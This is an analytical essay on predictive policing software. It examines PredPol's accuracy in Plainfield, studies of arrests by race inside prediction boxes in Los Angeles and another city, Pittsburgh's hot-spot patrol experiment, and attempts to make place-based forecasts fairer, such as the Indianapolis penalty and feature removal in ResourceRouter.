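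Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or less than half a percent, were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software predicted together, and 0.1% for burglary. Of the 336 reported crimes of the types PredPol was predicting, only 34 matched a prediction, so about 90% happened outside the predicted boxes or shifts.

The half-percent figure makes the predictions look worse than they were, because PredPol produced 80 a day while Plainfield had little more than one relevant crime a day. Even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. A fairer test is whether more crime occurred in the predicted boxes than in boxes placed at random. The Markup concluded that the predictions did only "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but a rough calculation gives a more mixed result.

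Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for about 460 boxes of the enlarged size. On average, about nine boxes for robbery and aggravated assault were active at any moment, covering 2% of the city. Of 139 such crimes, 20 (14%) happened inside active boxes, about seven times as many as would be expected if the boxes were placed at random. For burglary, about 16 boxes covered 3.4% of the city, and 8 of 116 crimes (7%) happened inside them, only twice as many as expected. The calculation doesn't account for crimes and police shifts both clustering at certain hours, and eight burglaries are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the software seems to have found some places where violent crime was concentrated, though a crime in any single box remained unlikely.

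This weakens the company's claim that moving boxes would deprive victims of protection. At Plainfield's rate, a department would lose coverage of about one reported crime for every 200 robbery and assault boxes it removed from a neighbourhood. The loss of protection would be even smaller in practice, because officers rarely stay in a box for the whole shift. The few recorded patrols in Plainfield lasted about 20 minutes on average. Residents of a flagged block, however, might meet extra officers on many nights when no crime occurred. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup for its article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) that predicting crime in the wrong places is "a destructive issue", because policing can have negative consequences.

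However, low accuracy does not show that the boxes were racially biased. A model can identify the neighbourhoods with the most robberies and still choose the wrong block or night. The Plainfield check matched predictions to crimes one by one. To test the defence that targeting follows crime, the journalists would have had to compare each neighbourhood's share of the predictions with its share of the crimes.

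The racial pattern in Plainfield was also more complicated than the national one. According to The Markup's data sheet *Plainfield, N.J.*, the most-targeted areas were at least 61% Latino, compared with 31% of the city as a whole, but only 12% Black, compared with 34%. The least-targeted areas were 52% Black. The city has only 35 block groups, and each of these categories contained just one or two, so a single housing complex or shopping street could have shaped the result.

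Plainfield is also just one small city, with about 54,000 people and few crimes for the software to learn from. When police in Elgin complained about the predictions, PredPol warned that its software might not be very effective in places with little crime. Yet it sold subscriptions to many such places. Niles, Illinois, had about half of Plainfield's population and received an average of 231 predictions a day.

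## Arrests inside the prediction boxes: the Los Angeles trial and a later natural experiment

The leaked predictions show where PredPol recommended patrols, but not what officers did when they arrived. Racial bias can enter at either stage, and correcting it at one does not correct it at the other. A prediction is biased if it directs patrols to an area out of proportion to the crime there. Officers' conduct is biased if they treat people in the same area differently because of race, for instance by searching Black drivers in situations where they would let white drivers go.

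Racial disparity can grow even without either kind of bias. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white residents. In one hot spot, police make 40 arrests of Black people and 10 of white people a year, and elsewhere they make 20 of each. Following an accurate forecast, police double their patrols in the hot spot, and arrests there double too, though officers treat everyone as before. Black people still make up 80% of arrests there, so a study of the racial mix in the hot spot would show no change. But citywide arrests rise from 60 to 100 for Black people and from 30 to 40 for white people, so the gap doubles from 30 arrests to 60.

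Two studies have measured arrests inside real PredPol boxes. In Los Angeles, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial difference between arrests under the algorithm's map and arrests under a human analyst's map. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found racial differences in another American city by comparing boxes that officers received with boxes they never saw.

### The Los Angeles trial

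The trial ran in three LAPD divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst separately drew 20 boxes in each division. The researchers randomly chose one map for the officers, who did not know whether the analyst or the algorithm had drawn it. After dropping the days when the analyst was absent, the researchers had 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's, counting each division separately.

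The researchers had designed the trial to measure crime. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's map and by 3.5% with the analyst's. Only the 7.4% drop was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that one map reduced crime more than the other.

Brantingham and colleagues later used arrest records from the same days to check whether the racial mix of arrests depended on the map. Across whole divisions, it hardly changed. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. A test that combined the three divisions gave a p-value of 0.70, meaning that if the choice of map had no effect, differences at least this large would appear by chance 70% of the time.

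This comparison could easily miss an effect of the boxes, because only about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside them. The arrests inside the boxes are more informative. North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, so its figures for algorithm days are adjusted.

| Division | Map | Black | Latino | White | Total arrests in boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes |
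|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 2 | 23 | 8 | 33 | 14.9 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 9 | 37 | 15 | 61 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 9 | 19 | 6 | 34 | 7.0 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 15 | 31 | 11 | 57 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 71 | 25 | 6 | 102 | 10.3 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 158 | 44 | 6 | 208 | 10.7 |

Arrests in the boxes nearly doubled with the algorithm's map, from 169 to 326, and the increase was statistically significant in every division. The racial mix again did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). But because the total was larger, the boxes had 100 more arrests of Black people on algorithm days and 12 more of white people.

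It is unclear whether the algorithm led to more arrests or only changed where they happened. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly, which suggests that only the locations changed. However, the boxes gained fewer than 160 arrests, while the divisions had more than 5,000 under each map, so ordinary variation in the totals could mask an increase that small.

The researchers attribute the doubling to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. They judge fairness by whether the same share of crimes leads to an arrest under both maps. That share did not differ significantly between the algorithm's boxes and the analyst's in North Hollywood or Southwest. In Foothill, it was significantly lower in the algorithm's boxes.

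The crime counts behind these percentages seem too high for the trial alone. In Southwest, the researchers counted 1,937 crimes in the algorithm's boxes. If these all happened on the 117 algorithm days, 20 small boxes together had about 17 crimes a day, or more than 3% of the crime the LAPD records citywide. The counts probably cover a longer period, which the paper does not specify. If so, the percentages don't measure the chance that a crime in a box led to an arrest, though the comparison between the maps may still be sound if the researchers counted crimes the same way for both.

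### What the null result supports

The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests across these divisions. Because days were randomly assigned to one map or the other, it is unlikely that some other difference between the days hid a large effect. At the National Academies workshop, Ratcliffe recommended a similar comparison with existing policing.

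But the analysts' maps may have had a racial bias of their own. The analysts drew on police intelligence, and if that led them to send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would have produced a similar mix of arrests. The test would also have found no difference if officers in Southwest, under both maps, arrested Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

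The trial also could not test for one of the main concerns about prediction boxes. Ferguson has argued that just knowing an area is flagged may make officers more suspicious of the people in it. In Los Angeles, officers received 20 flagged areas with either map, and commanders had described all of them as the places with the highest risk of crime. If that label made officers more likely to arrest Black people, it could have done so on both kinds of day.

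The boxes contained too few arrests to rule out a sizeable difference between the maps, even in a direct comparison. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points lower with the algorithm's map to 17 points higher. The trial could easily have missed an increase of 10 points, which would matter a great deal to residents.

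The racial mix of overall arrests in Southwest may also have differed between analyst days and algorithm days. Police arrested 110 white people on analyst days and 73 on the same number of algorithm days, while arrests of Black and Latino people were each only about 4% lower on algorithm days. A test of the racial mix in Southwest alone gives a p-value of about 0.05. This is weak evidence, since chance could easily produce such a result in one of three divisions, though Jabri later found a somewhat similar pattern for violent crime elsewhere.

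The researchers had no data on stops, searches or brief detentions, which are far more common than arrests. Only 1.6% of the LAPD's about 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public were arrests. Brantingham and colleagues thought the algorithm was unlikely to have increased stops without increasing arrests, because officers would have had to arrest a smaller share of the people they stopped. This argument is reasonable for the divisions as a whole, but arrests did increase inside the boxes, so stops may well have increased there too.

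The published tables also do not separate arrests by offence, though LAPD officers made arrests under 520 criminal codes in 2012. Burglary arrests, which a burglary forecast is supposed to make possible, are therefore counted together with arrests for crimes that police discover themselves, such as drug possession.

Brantingham and Mohler's stake in PredPol is a good reason to want an independent replication. But they published the counts, so anyone can check the statistics and see how few arrests they analyzed. The LAPD stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after years of local resistance and national criticism about racial bias, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

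### Boxes that officers never saw

Jabri wanted to compare what happens in a prediction box with what happens in a similar place that officers are not asked to patrol. The rest of a city would be a poor comparison, because the algorithm chooses boxes for their high crime. She found a better one in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. The jurisdiction, which she had promised not to name, has over a million residents, of whom 15–20% are Black, 40–45% white and 25–30% Hispanic.

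For the day shift, the software selected the 24 boxes with the highest scores in each police district, and officers were supposed to visit them between calls. Until 20 November 2019, the scores depended on thefts from cars, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about gunshots. The department then added burglaries of homes and businesses, and this changed which boxes the software selected. The official in charge told Jabri that the change came about randomly. Officers still received a map labelled "All Crimes", so they had little reason to notice the change.

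After the change, PredPol's software kept calculating the old list in the background. Jabri could therefore see which boxes officers would have received under the old settings. Some of these were also on the new map, but others were not, and these undelivered boxes serve as controls. Her model is, in simplified form:

$$Y_{it} = \beta D_{it} + \delta A_{it} + \xi P_{it} + \text{controls}$$

- $Y_{it}$ is the number of crimes in box $i$ during shift $t$.
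- $A_{it}$ is 1 if the box is on the old list, whether or not officers received it.
- $D_{it}$ is 1 if the box is on the old list and officers received that list, which happened only before the change.
- $P_{it}$ is 1 if officers received the box on the new map, after the change.
- $\beta$ is the effect of delivering a box to officers.

Before the change, expected crime in a box on the old list includes $\beta + \delta$. After the change, expected crime in a box that is only on the old list includes $\delta$ but not $\beta$, so the difference is $\beta$. The controls adjust for each box's usual level of crime, its crimes over the past week and year, and anything that affected the whole district on a given day. Jabri's data run from May 2019 to March 2020, ending just before the pandemic disrupted crime and policing.

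Delivering a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes, counting each box once per shift. This is a fall of about 30% from the average of 9.3, but the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from almost no reduction to about 60%. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight neighbouring boxes, so it does not seem to have moved next door.

As a check, Jabri compared boxes just above the cut-off for the map with boxes just below it. She did not have PredPol's risk scores, so she trained a neural network to estimate them. She found a fall of 64%, which is surprisingly large for occasional patrols between calls. She also had to leave out the roughly 8% of boxes that the network misclassified. The check supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

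Jabri had no records of where officers went, so she measured the effect of recommending patrols, not of the patrols themselves. Her evidence that officers visited the boxes is indirect. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 delivered boxes, perhaps because officers heard the shots or residents were more willing to call with police nearby.

PredPol's forecasts also used the calls about gunshots as an input. Delivering a box could therefore create feedback in both directions at once, with these calls raising the box's future score and prevented robberies lowering it.

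### White arrests for violence and Black arrests in traffic

Jabri then estimated how delivery changed the number of Black, Hispanic and white people arrested in a box. The groups had different numbers of arrests to begin with, so she divided each change by the number of arrests that her model expected without delivery. For aggravated assault and robbery, the results were:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
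|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests expected without delivery, per 1,000 boxes | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Estimated change after delivery | −0.34 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Change as a share of expected arrests | −82% | −8% | +19% |

The racial disparity in arrests for serious violence grew because police arrested fewer white people, not more Black people. The difference between the changes in Black and white arrests was only marginally significant in the boxes themselves (p = 0.085) but clearer when Jabri included the neighbouring boxes (p = 0.019). With those included, arrests of white people fell by 68% and arrests of Black people rose by 24%, though the rise could easily have been due to chance.

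This result is hard to interpret as harm to Black residents. Patrols may have deterred mainly white offenders. Or they may have deterred everyone, but officers who were already nearby then caught a larger share of the remaining Black suspects, perhaps because of bias or because of which crimes they happened to be close to. Arrest data alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The number of arrests is also small. Jabri reports rates, but her figures imply that in all the delivered boxes, police arrested only about two white people and 24 Black people for serious violence. Without delivery, her model predicts about 11 arrests of white people and 26 of Black people. A few more arrests of white people would have changed the result considerably. The estimate for Black people is consistent with anything from a fall in arrests of about two thirds to a rise of about a half.

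For serious property crime, arrests fell for all three groups, and Jabri found no significant racial difference. The estimated fall for white people was 100% because officers had arrested no white people for these crimes in the delivered boxes, which shows how little data there was.

The traffic result is more worrying. Recorded traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000 delivered boxes, compared with an average of 1.7, a marginally significant increase. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents also rose, with marginal significance, while arrests of white and Hispanic people did not change significantly. The effect on Black people was larger than on white people, relative to the arrests expected without delivery (p = 0.047).

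Here the disparity comes from additional arrests of Black people in traffic stops, where officers have much more choice than when they respond to a robbery. Many drivers break some traffic rule, and officers decide whom to stop and whether to make an arrest. Jabri interprets her results as consistent with the boxes making racially unequal enforcement worse. Other explanations are possible, because she had no data on who was driving through the boxes or how they drove.

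Jabri tested for a difference between Black and white arrests four times, and two of the p-values were below 0.05. None was below 0.0125, the threshold under a common correction for four tests. Her racial results are therefore a warning, but they need replication, especially for traffic, before the effect can be considered established. An earlier draft with the same title (Jabri 2021) used the same design and reported the same main findings. In the 2023 version, she planned to extend the analysis to other American cities.

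### How both studies can be right

The two studies can both be right because they used different comparisons. Suppose that without any boxes, police in some area would arrest 10 Black and 10 white people in a month, and that telling officers a place is high-risk leads them to arrest four more Black people and one more white person. In a trial like the one in Los Angeles, officers have boxes under both maps, so they arrest 14 Black and 11 white people either way, and the researchers find no difference. A study like Jabri's compares those 14 and 11 arrests with the 10 and 10 made without boxes, and finds that the boxes increased the disparity.

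The two studies also measured different outcomes. Brantingham and colleagues combined arrests for every offence, so a change in traffic arrests could have gone unnoticed in the total. Jabri separated violent, property and traffic cases, which made such a change easier to see but left her with very few arrests in each category. The Los Angeles algorithm based its forecasts only on property crimes, while the one in Jabri's jurisdiction also used violent crimes and calls about gunshots.

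The Los Angeles trial is the more relevant study for a department choosing between an analyst and an algorithm. Jabri's evidence is less certain, but it is more relevant to deciding whether to send officers to prediction boxes at all.

### A few places and much of the citywide gap

Where extra patrols go affects citywide disparity even if the boxes don't change how officers behave. Neil and MacDonald measured how much a few places contribute to that disparity, using arrests from 2014 to 2019 in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Tucson and Colorado Springs. They assigned each arrest to the census block group where it happened and divided the number of arrests of each racial group by that group's citywide population.

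In Los Angeles, police made 0.481 arrests per Black resident over the period and 0.086 per resident who was neither Black nor Hispanic, a gap of 0.395. Arrests in the quarter of block groups with the most arrests accounted for 0.345 of that gap, or 87%. The top 5% of block groups accounted for nearly half of the gap.

Ranking places by crime is more relevant to forecasting because place-based tools choose them that way. Arrests in the 5% of block groups with the most recorded crime accounted for about 40% of the gap in New York and Los Angeles, at least a third in Chicago and Colorado Springs, and about 20% in Washington and Tucson. A forecast that sends officers to high-crime areas therefore sends them to places where arrests already account for much of the disparity. If the racial proportions of arrests there stay the same, the citywide gap will grow if officers make more arrests, as in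 the example with one hot spot, and shrink if they make fewer.

The study doesn't establish why arrests are so concentrated. Police may be arresting the people who commit the crimes in these places, or their heavier presence may lead to more arrests for minor offences. The relationship between crime and arrests hardly changed when Neil and MacDonald adjusted for poverty, racial composition and other characteristics of an area. This doesn't rule out biased conduct, because the researchers could not tell whether the arrests were justified. They suggest checking whether violent areas have many arrests for drug possession, a pattern that could mean police use minor offences as a pretext.

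Another way to separate police presence from police conduct is to compare arrests with the time officers spend in an area. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that did this in six large cities. Police made on average 24% more arrests per hour in neighbourhoods with much larger shares of Black residents. Longer patrols can't explain this difference, but more crime could, so it is not a direct measure of bias either.

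### Patrols that make few arrests

Police can patrol high-crime places in very different ways. Naftel (2025), in *Can Policing Increase Participation?*, used a field experiment that randomised both officers' presence and their tactics. Some neighbourhoods received intensive patrols that led to many stops and arrests, while others received patrols that emphasised contact with residents over enforcement.

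A trial in Pittsburgh shows how few arrests a forecasting programme can involve. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, predicted serious violent crime in cells of 500 by 500 feet. They split each of the city's six police zones in half. Police received the predicted hot spots in one half, while those in the other half served as controls, and the halves switched roles each week. At any time, the programme covered 36 hot spots, about 0.5% of the city.

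Under department policy, officers were supposed to talk with residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. Over a year, they made more than 24,000 patrols in the hot spots they had received. During these patrols and the half hour after each one, police made only four arrests. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances.

Serious violent crime was 25% lower in the patrolled hot spots than in the controls, a difference of 24 crimes. There were 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims, a reduction of about 40%. Foot patrols, but not car patrols, were associated with less crime. At least on this small scale, patrols guided by a forecast can protect people in high-crime areas without many arrests.

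The arrest figures are not directly comparable with those from Los Angeles, where the researchers counted every arrest in a box on a given day, including arrests by officers whom the map had not sent there. The small number of arrests is also not evidence that residents welcomed the patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not measure how the programme affected relations between residents and police, and they recommended studying this before a city adopts a similar one.

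## Indianapolis and ResourceRouter: attempts to correct a place-based model

Pittsburgh tried to limit the harm of extra patrols through its instructions to officers, and it mixed two types of hot spot to spread patrols across the city. Researchers have also tried changing the forecasts so that prediction boxes fall more evenly across racial groups or neighbourhoods. PredPol's founders tested one such change in 2018 on data from Indianapolis, and researchers working with SoundThinking tested another in 2024 on ResourceRouter.

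### A penalty for unequal patrols

In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues fitted a self-exciting model to crimes recorded in Indianapolis in 2012 and tested it on crimes from 2013. They divided the city into cells of 300 by 300 metres and made separate forecasts for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Each day, they designated the 50 highest-scoring cells as hot spots.

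If every hot spot got the same amount of patrol, Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The model behind these figures was not quite PredPol's, because its background rate depended partly on how many Black, Hispanic and white people lived around each cell. People often cite the figures as what PredPol would have done in Indianapolis, but the commercial software used no such data, so its disparities could have been larger or smaller.

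To reduce the disparities, the researchers changed what the program tries to achieve when it estimates the model. Normally it looks for the values that best fit past crimes. In the corrected version it looks for the values that maximise

$$\log L - \chi F, \qquad F = \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

- $\log L$, the log-likelihood, measures how well the model fits past crimes.
- $p_m$ is the share of racial group $m$ living in the hot spots on an average day.
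- $F$ adds up the squared differences between each pair of groups. It is zero if all groups receive the same patrol per head, which is demographic parity.
- $\chi$ sets how much weight the program gives to equality.

For example, suppose the hot spots contain 3% of the city's Black residents and 1.5% of its white residents. The difference is 0.015, and its square is 0.000225. Multiplying this by $\chi$, which was 100 million in the Indianapolis test, gives a penalty of 22,500 points. The program will therefore trade some fit to past crimes for more equal patrols. It does this mainly by changing the weights on the racial make-up of each cell. A lower weight on the number of Black residents, for instance, lowers the scores of the cells where many of them live. The correction therefore requires race data, which supporters of place-based prediction stress that their models don't need.

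The penalty brought patrol per head close to even for robbery and car theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more than white residents, because the researchers had chosen one value of $\chi$ in advance for all four crimes. Many hot spots moved to mostly white areas in the north and south of the city, and others to downtown. As in Baltimore, the people officers meet downtown may live elsewhere, so the penalty may have equalized patrol less among the people officers meet than among the residents counted in the census.

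The correction made the forecasts much less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the share of crimes inside the hot spots by the hot spots' share of the land, so random hot spots would score about 1. The original model scored 30% to 250% higher than the corrected one, depending on the type of crime. Both models flagged 50 cells a day, so the corrected hot spots contained 23% to 71% fewer crimes. If the crime records are biased, some of this loss is not real, because a forecast that reproduces the bias scores higher.

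The corrected model still scored between 6 and just over 15, and Mohler and colleagues suggest that it might beat human analysts, who had scored below 3 in Los Angeles. This comparison is weak because the score depends heavily on a city's geography and the size of the boxes, and the analyst in Maidstone scored about 60 by the same measure.

### How the cost grows

The Indianapolis test used only two settings, no penalty and a very large one, so it can't show how accuracy falls as the penalty grows. To see what to expect, suppose a department has six boxes to divide between two districts of equal population, District A, which is almost entirely Black, and District B, which is almost entirely white. The busiest cells in A have 12, 10, 9, 7, 6 and 5 burglaries a year, and the busiest in B have 4, 3 and 2.

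| Boxes in A | Boxes in B | Burglaries inside the boxes | Lost by the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 49 | |
| 5 | 1 | 48 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 45 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 5 |

The first swap trades a cell with five burglaries for one with four, and the last trades a cell with seven for one with two. Each swap loses more burglaries than the one before, because the department starts with the swaps that lose the fewest. A department could therefore remove part of a disparity and still cover nearly as many burglaries, even if removing all of it would mean covering far fewer.

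Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, reached a similar view using a different method, a linear programme that limits racial inequality in how police allocate patrols. In his hypothetical city, full equality reduced the number of crimes covered from 30 to 17. He expected similarly large losses in many real cities. He thought the most a department could realistically hope to say was that its forecasts would not make existing disparities worse.

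Choosing a setting for the Indianapolis model is also hard, because no police chief could know how many burglaries a penalty of 100 million corresponds to. In *FiSH*, Deepak P (2021) offers a way round this with a program that produces several sets of hot spots, from the most noteworthy to the most equal, so that officials can compare them and pick one. The tests used data on human development, not crime, so it is unclear how well the program would work for police.

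### Why PredPol left its model alone

PredPol's chief executive defended the decision as protecting the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The founders had similarly argued in their paper that the penalty removes some of the bias if high recorded crime in minority areas comes from biased arrests, but that if it comes from more victimisation, the penalty moves police away from people who need them, and crime there may rise further. The founders did not try to find out which was true in Indianapolis.

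The company's reason is somewhat persuasive for the four crimes in the test, because police usually learn of these crimes from victims. It is less persuasive if the forecasts were as poor elsewhere as they were in Plainfield.

The company's decision not to tell its customers is harder to defend. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol did not give the study to police departments because it was academic work done independently of the company. But two of the researchers were on the company's board, and a department might reasonably have wanted to decide for itself how to balance protection and parity.

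Unlike its competitor PredPol, HunchLab evened out the number of predictions across neighbourhoods, its creator, Robert Cheetham, told The Markup. He said he did not want police to use the maps as an excuse for being around too much. This adjustment required no data on race, and it limited how many boxes any one neighbourhood could receive. SoundThinking later acquired HunchLab and built ResourceRouter on it.

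### Removing features from ResourceRouter

PredPol's formula uses only past crimes, but ResourceRouter uses about 150 features, including past crimes, the weather, the time of day, distances to places such as bus stops and hospitals, and census data. The software uses these to estimate the chance of a crime in each 250-by-250-metre cell during a police shift. Some of the features are obvious proxies for race, so one possible correction is to remove them.

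Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, tested this correction. Two of the five researchers worked for SoundThinking, which had an interest in a favourable result. But they published their code and detailed tables, so readers can check their conclusion about accuracy. The method works as follows:

1. Train the model on all features and measure each one's gain, meaning how much it contributes to the predictions.
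2. Measure how strongly each feature correlates with the share of residents in a racial group.
3. Make a first cut of features with a correlation above 0.5, and retrain the model.
4. Score each remaining feature on its gain and correlation together, remove those above a chosen limit, and retrain again.
5. Repeat the fourth step until no feature is above the limit. Stop earlier if AUC falls by more than 10% or after five rounds.

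The paper is inconsistent about the first cut. In one place it applies to features with low gain, in another to those with gain above 0.1, and in a third to all features regardless of gain. The later rounds use a precise formula:

$$s = \frac{\ln(2 + 10gc + 20gc^3) - 0.69}{2}$$

Here $g$ is a feature's gain, $c$ is the strength of its correlation with race, and $s$ is the score that the researchers compared with a limit of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.3, depending on the test. A feature with a gain of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.4 scores about 0.12, so the 0.05 limit would remove it and the other two would keep it. If its gain were only 0.01, it would score about 0.01 and stay at all three limits. A proxy for race can therefore remain if the model hardly uses it.

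Retraining matters because features overlap. If the program removes the share of rented homes, the model may rely more on average rent, which carries some of the same information. The program can detect this in the next round and remove average rent too.

### What happened to accuracy

The researchers tried the method on models for four unnamed police agencies in different regions of the United States. The features most often above the correlation cut-off were the share of residents below the poverty line, the share of rented homes, and median household income. The poverty figure was not part of the real product; the researchers had added it, along with other census data, to give the method more to remove.

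One sentence in the results states that removing the features "did significantly degrade the performance of the model". This contradicts both the abstract and the very next sentence, which reports no significant change in any of the four cities. The tables support the abstract, so the researchers probably left out the word "not". These are examples of models that went through all five rounds:

| Agency | Crime | Group used for the correlation | AUC before | AUC after five rounds |
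|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gunfire | Hispanic | 0.723 | 0.719 |
| B | Gunfire | Black | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| C | Violent crime | Black | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| D | Burglary | Hispanic | 0.842 | 0.836 |

Most of the other averages also changed by less than 0.01. AUC fell most for robbery in Agency A, from 0.907 to 0.861, but the lower figure came from a single run, and AUC was back at 0.908 after the next round.

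Accuracy held up partly because the method often had little to remove. Of the 872 trained models the researchers started with, only 322 went on to another round after the first cut. In some cases even the first cut seems to have removed nothing. For example, every published statistic for Black residents and gunfire in Agency A is identical before and after it. In such cases, an unchanged AUC doesn't show that the software can do without proxies.

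Where the method did remove features, Einarsson and colleagues say accuracy stayed stable because other features carried the same information about crime. This is plausible with 150 features, but those other features may also have carried the same information about race as the removed ones.

### From race-free features to race-free patrols

The method checks features one at a time, although the model combines them. Suppose nine features are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the Black share of the population, well below the 0.5 cut-off. If a model adds them up with equal weight, the total has a correlation of 0.9 with the Black share. Real features are correlated with each other, so the increase would usually be smaller, but a model's predictions can still correlate strongly with race after the method removes every strong proxy.

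Each run also checked only one measure of race. A model without features linked to the Hispanic share of the population could keep others linked to the Black share. In Agency A's gunfire model, the method went through five rounds for Hispanic residents and none for Black residents. A department would need to apply all the relevant measures to the same model, and Einarsson and colleagues did not report testing this.

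Crime history is the most important feature that can correlate with a neighbourhood's racial makeup. In one model for car theft, two features that appear to measure crime over the previous 364 days had correlations above 0.5 with the Hispanic share of the population. In most of the models, crime history stayed below the correlation cut-off, so they could still use it for prediction. If recorded crime is higher in Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods, a model can keep directing patrols there without any census data.

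PredPol's formula used only crime history, so there were no other features correlated with race to remove. Its leaked predictions still fell disproportionately on Black and Latino neighbourhoods in most jurisdictions. Leaving out features correlated with race is therefore not enough to produce racially equal patrols.

Einarsson and colleagues did not measure the distribution of patrols by race, even though they used demographic parity as their fairness standard. They acknowledge that the corrected model may still be sending police to the same places, and that this could explain why it remained accurate. They had the forecasts and the census data, so they could have counted the residents of each racial group in the highest-scoring cells before and after the correction. AUC can't replace this count because it covers all cells and shifts, while officers patrol only the few with the highest scores.

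The researchers also question whether a department should remove every feature that correlates with race. They argue that if crime really is higher in some segregated neighbourhoods, discarding crime data only because it correlates with race would be a mistake. This is a reasonable argument for policing in proportion to crime, but a department that accepts it can't also present feature removal as a way to achieve demographic parity.

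### Spreading patrols across Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh tried to spread patrols geographically without using race data or a penalty. Fitzpatrick and colleagues first compared ten forecasting methods on past records of serious violent crime. For areas small enough to patrol, simply counting each cell's crimes over the previous year was the most accurate method. An early version of PredPol's model ranked last.

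In a simulated programme covering 1% of the city, about 70% of the simple count's selections were the same cells every week of the three-year test, which the researchers called chronic hot spots. A programme that patrols only these cells can be unfair even if fairness means patrolling in proportion to crime. If police have 36 hot spots, the cell ranked 36th gets patrols every week and the cell ranked 37th gets none, though their expected crime may be almost identical.

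To reach more places, the researchers trained a neural network to predict how far crime in a cell would rise above that cell's own average. A quiet street with a sudden run of robberies could outrank a shopping street with its usual number. They called the places with the largest predicted rises temporary hot spots, and gave police 18 of each type every week. They trained the network on crimes and emergency calls, leaving out arrests and drug offences to limit enforcement bias. But they included public drunkenness and disorderly conduct, which officers often discover themselves, so some of that bias could remain.

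They measured how widely each method spread its choices with an entropy index:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all selections that went to cell $i$. If a method divides its choices equally among $N$ cells, $H$ equals $\log_2 N$. On past data, $H$ was 6.38 for chronic hot spots and 10.53 for temporary ones. This is like rotating evenly among about 83 cells in the first case and about 1,480 in the second.

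The field experiment, in which police patrolled each half of a zone in alternate weeks, gave these results for serious violent crime:

| | Chronic hot spots | Temporary hot spots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the city selected at least once in the year | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Crimes in hot spots that police did not receive | 80 | 15 |
| Crimes in hot spots that police received | 61 | 10 |
| Difference | −19 (24%) | −5 (33%) |

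Patrols at temporary hot spots were therefore associated with a larger percentage reduction but prevented fewer crimes. The difference of five crimes is also uncertain, because it was statistically significant when the researchers accounted for the number of patrols but only marginally significant in a simpler comparison.

The loss from mixing the two types was modest. On past data, a half-and-half programme covered about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's serious violent crime than one with only chronic hot spots. Pittsburgh had 1,461 such crimes in the year of the experiment, so the mixed programme's hot spots would have included about 22 fewer of them. If patrols prevent a quarter of the crimes in hot spots, spreading patrols more widely would mean preventing five or six fewer crimes a year.

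Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted this spread as a gain in equity, but they did not report the race of people living in either type of hot spot. About 65% of Pittsburgh's residents were white, so a wider spread might bring patrols closer to demographic parity, but not if the temporary hot spots were mostly in Black residential areas. The experiment can't show which was the case, although the researchers recommend using demographic data to check such programmes for unequal effects.

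They also suggest choosing at random among chronic hot spots with similar forecasts. This would help the cell ranked 37th and barely reduce accuracy, since the cells being swapped have nearly the same expected crime. It would do little about a large gap between neighbourhoods.

### Who bears the cost

The three corrections equalise different things, so their losses of accuracy are not prices for the same benefit.

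| Correction | What it makes more equal | Loss of accuracy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis penalty | Patrol per resident of each racial group | 23% to 71% fewer crimes inside the hot spots | Victims in areas that lose patrols |
| ResourceRouter feature removal | No effect on patrols measured | AUC mostly changed by less than 0.01 | Unknown, and possibly nobody if patrols stay in the same places |
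| Pittsburgh mix | Patrol across places | About 1.5 percentage points less of the city's violent crime inside the hot spots | Victims near chronic hot spots, and residents of quieter areas who get extra patrols |

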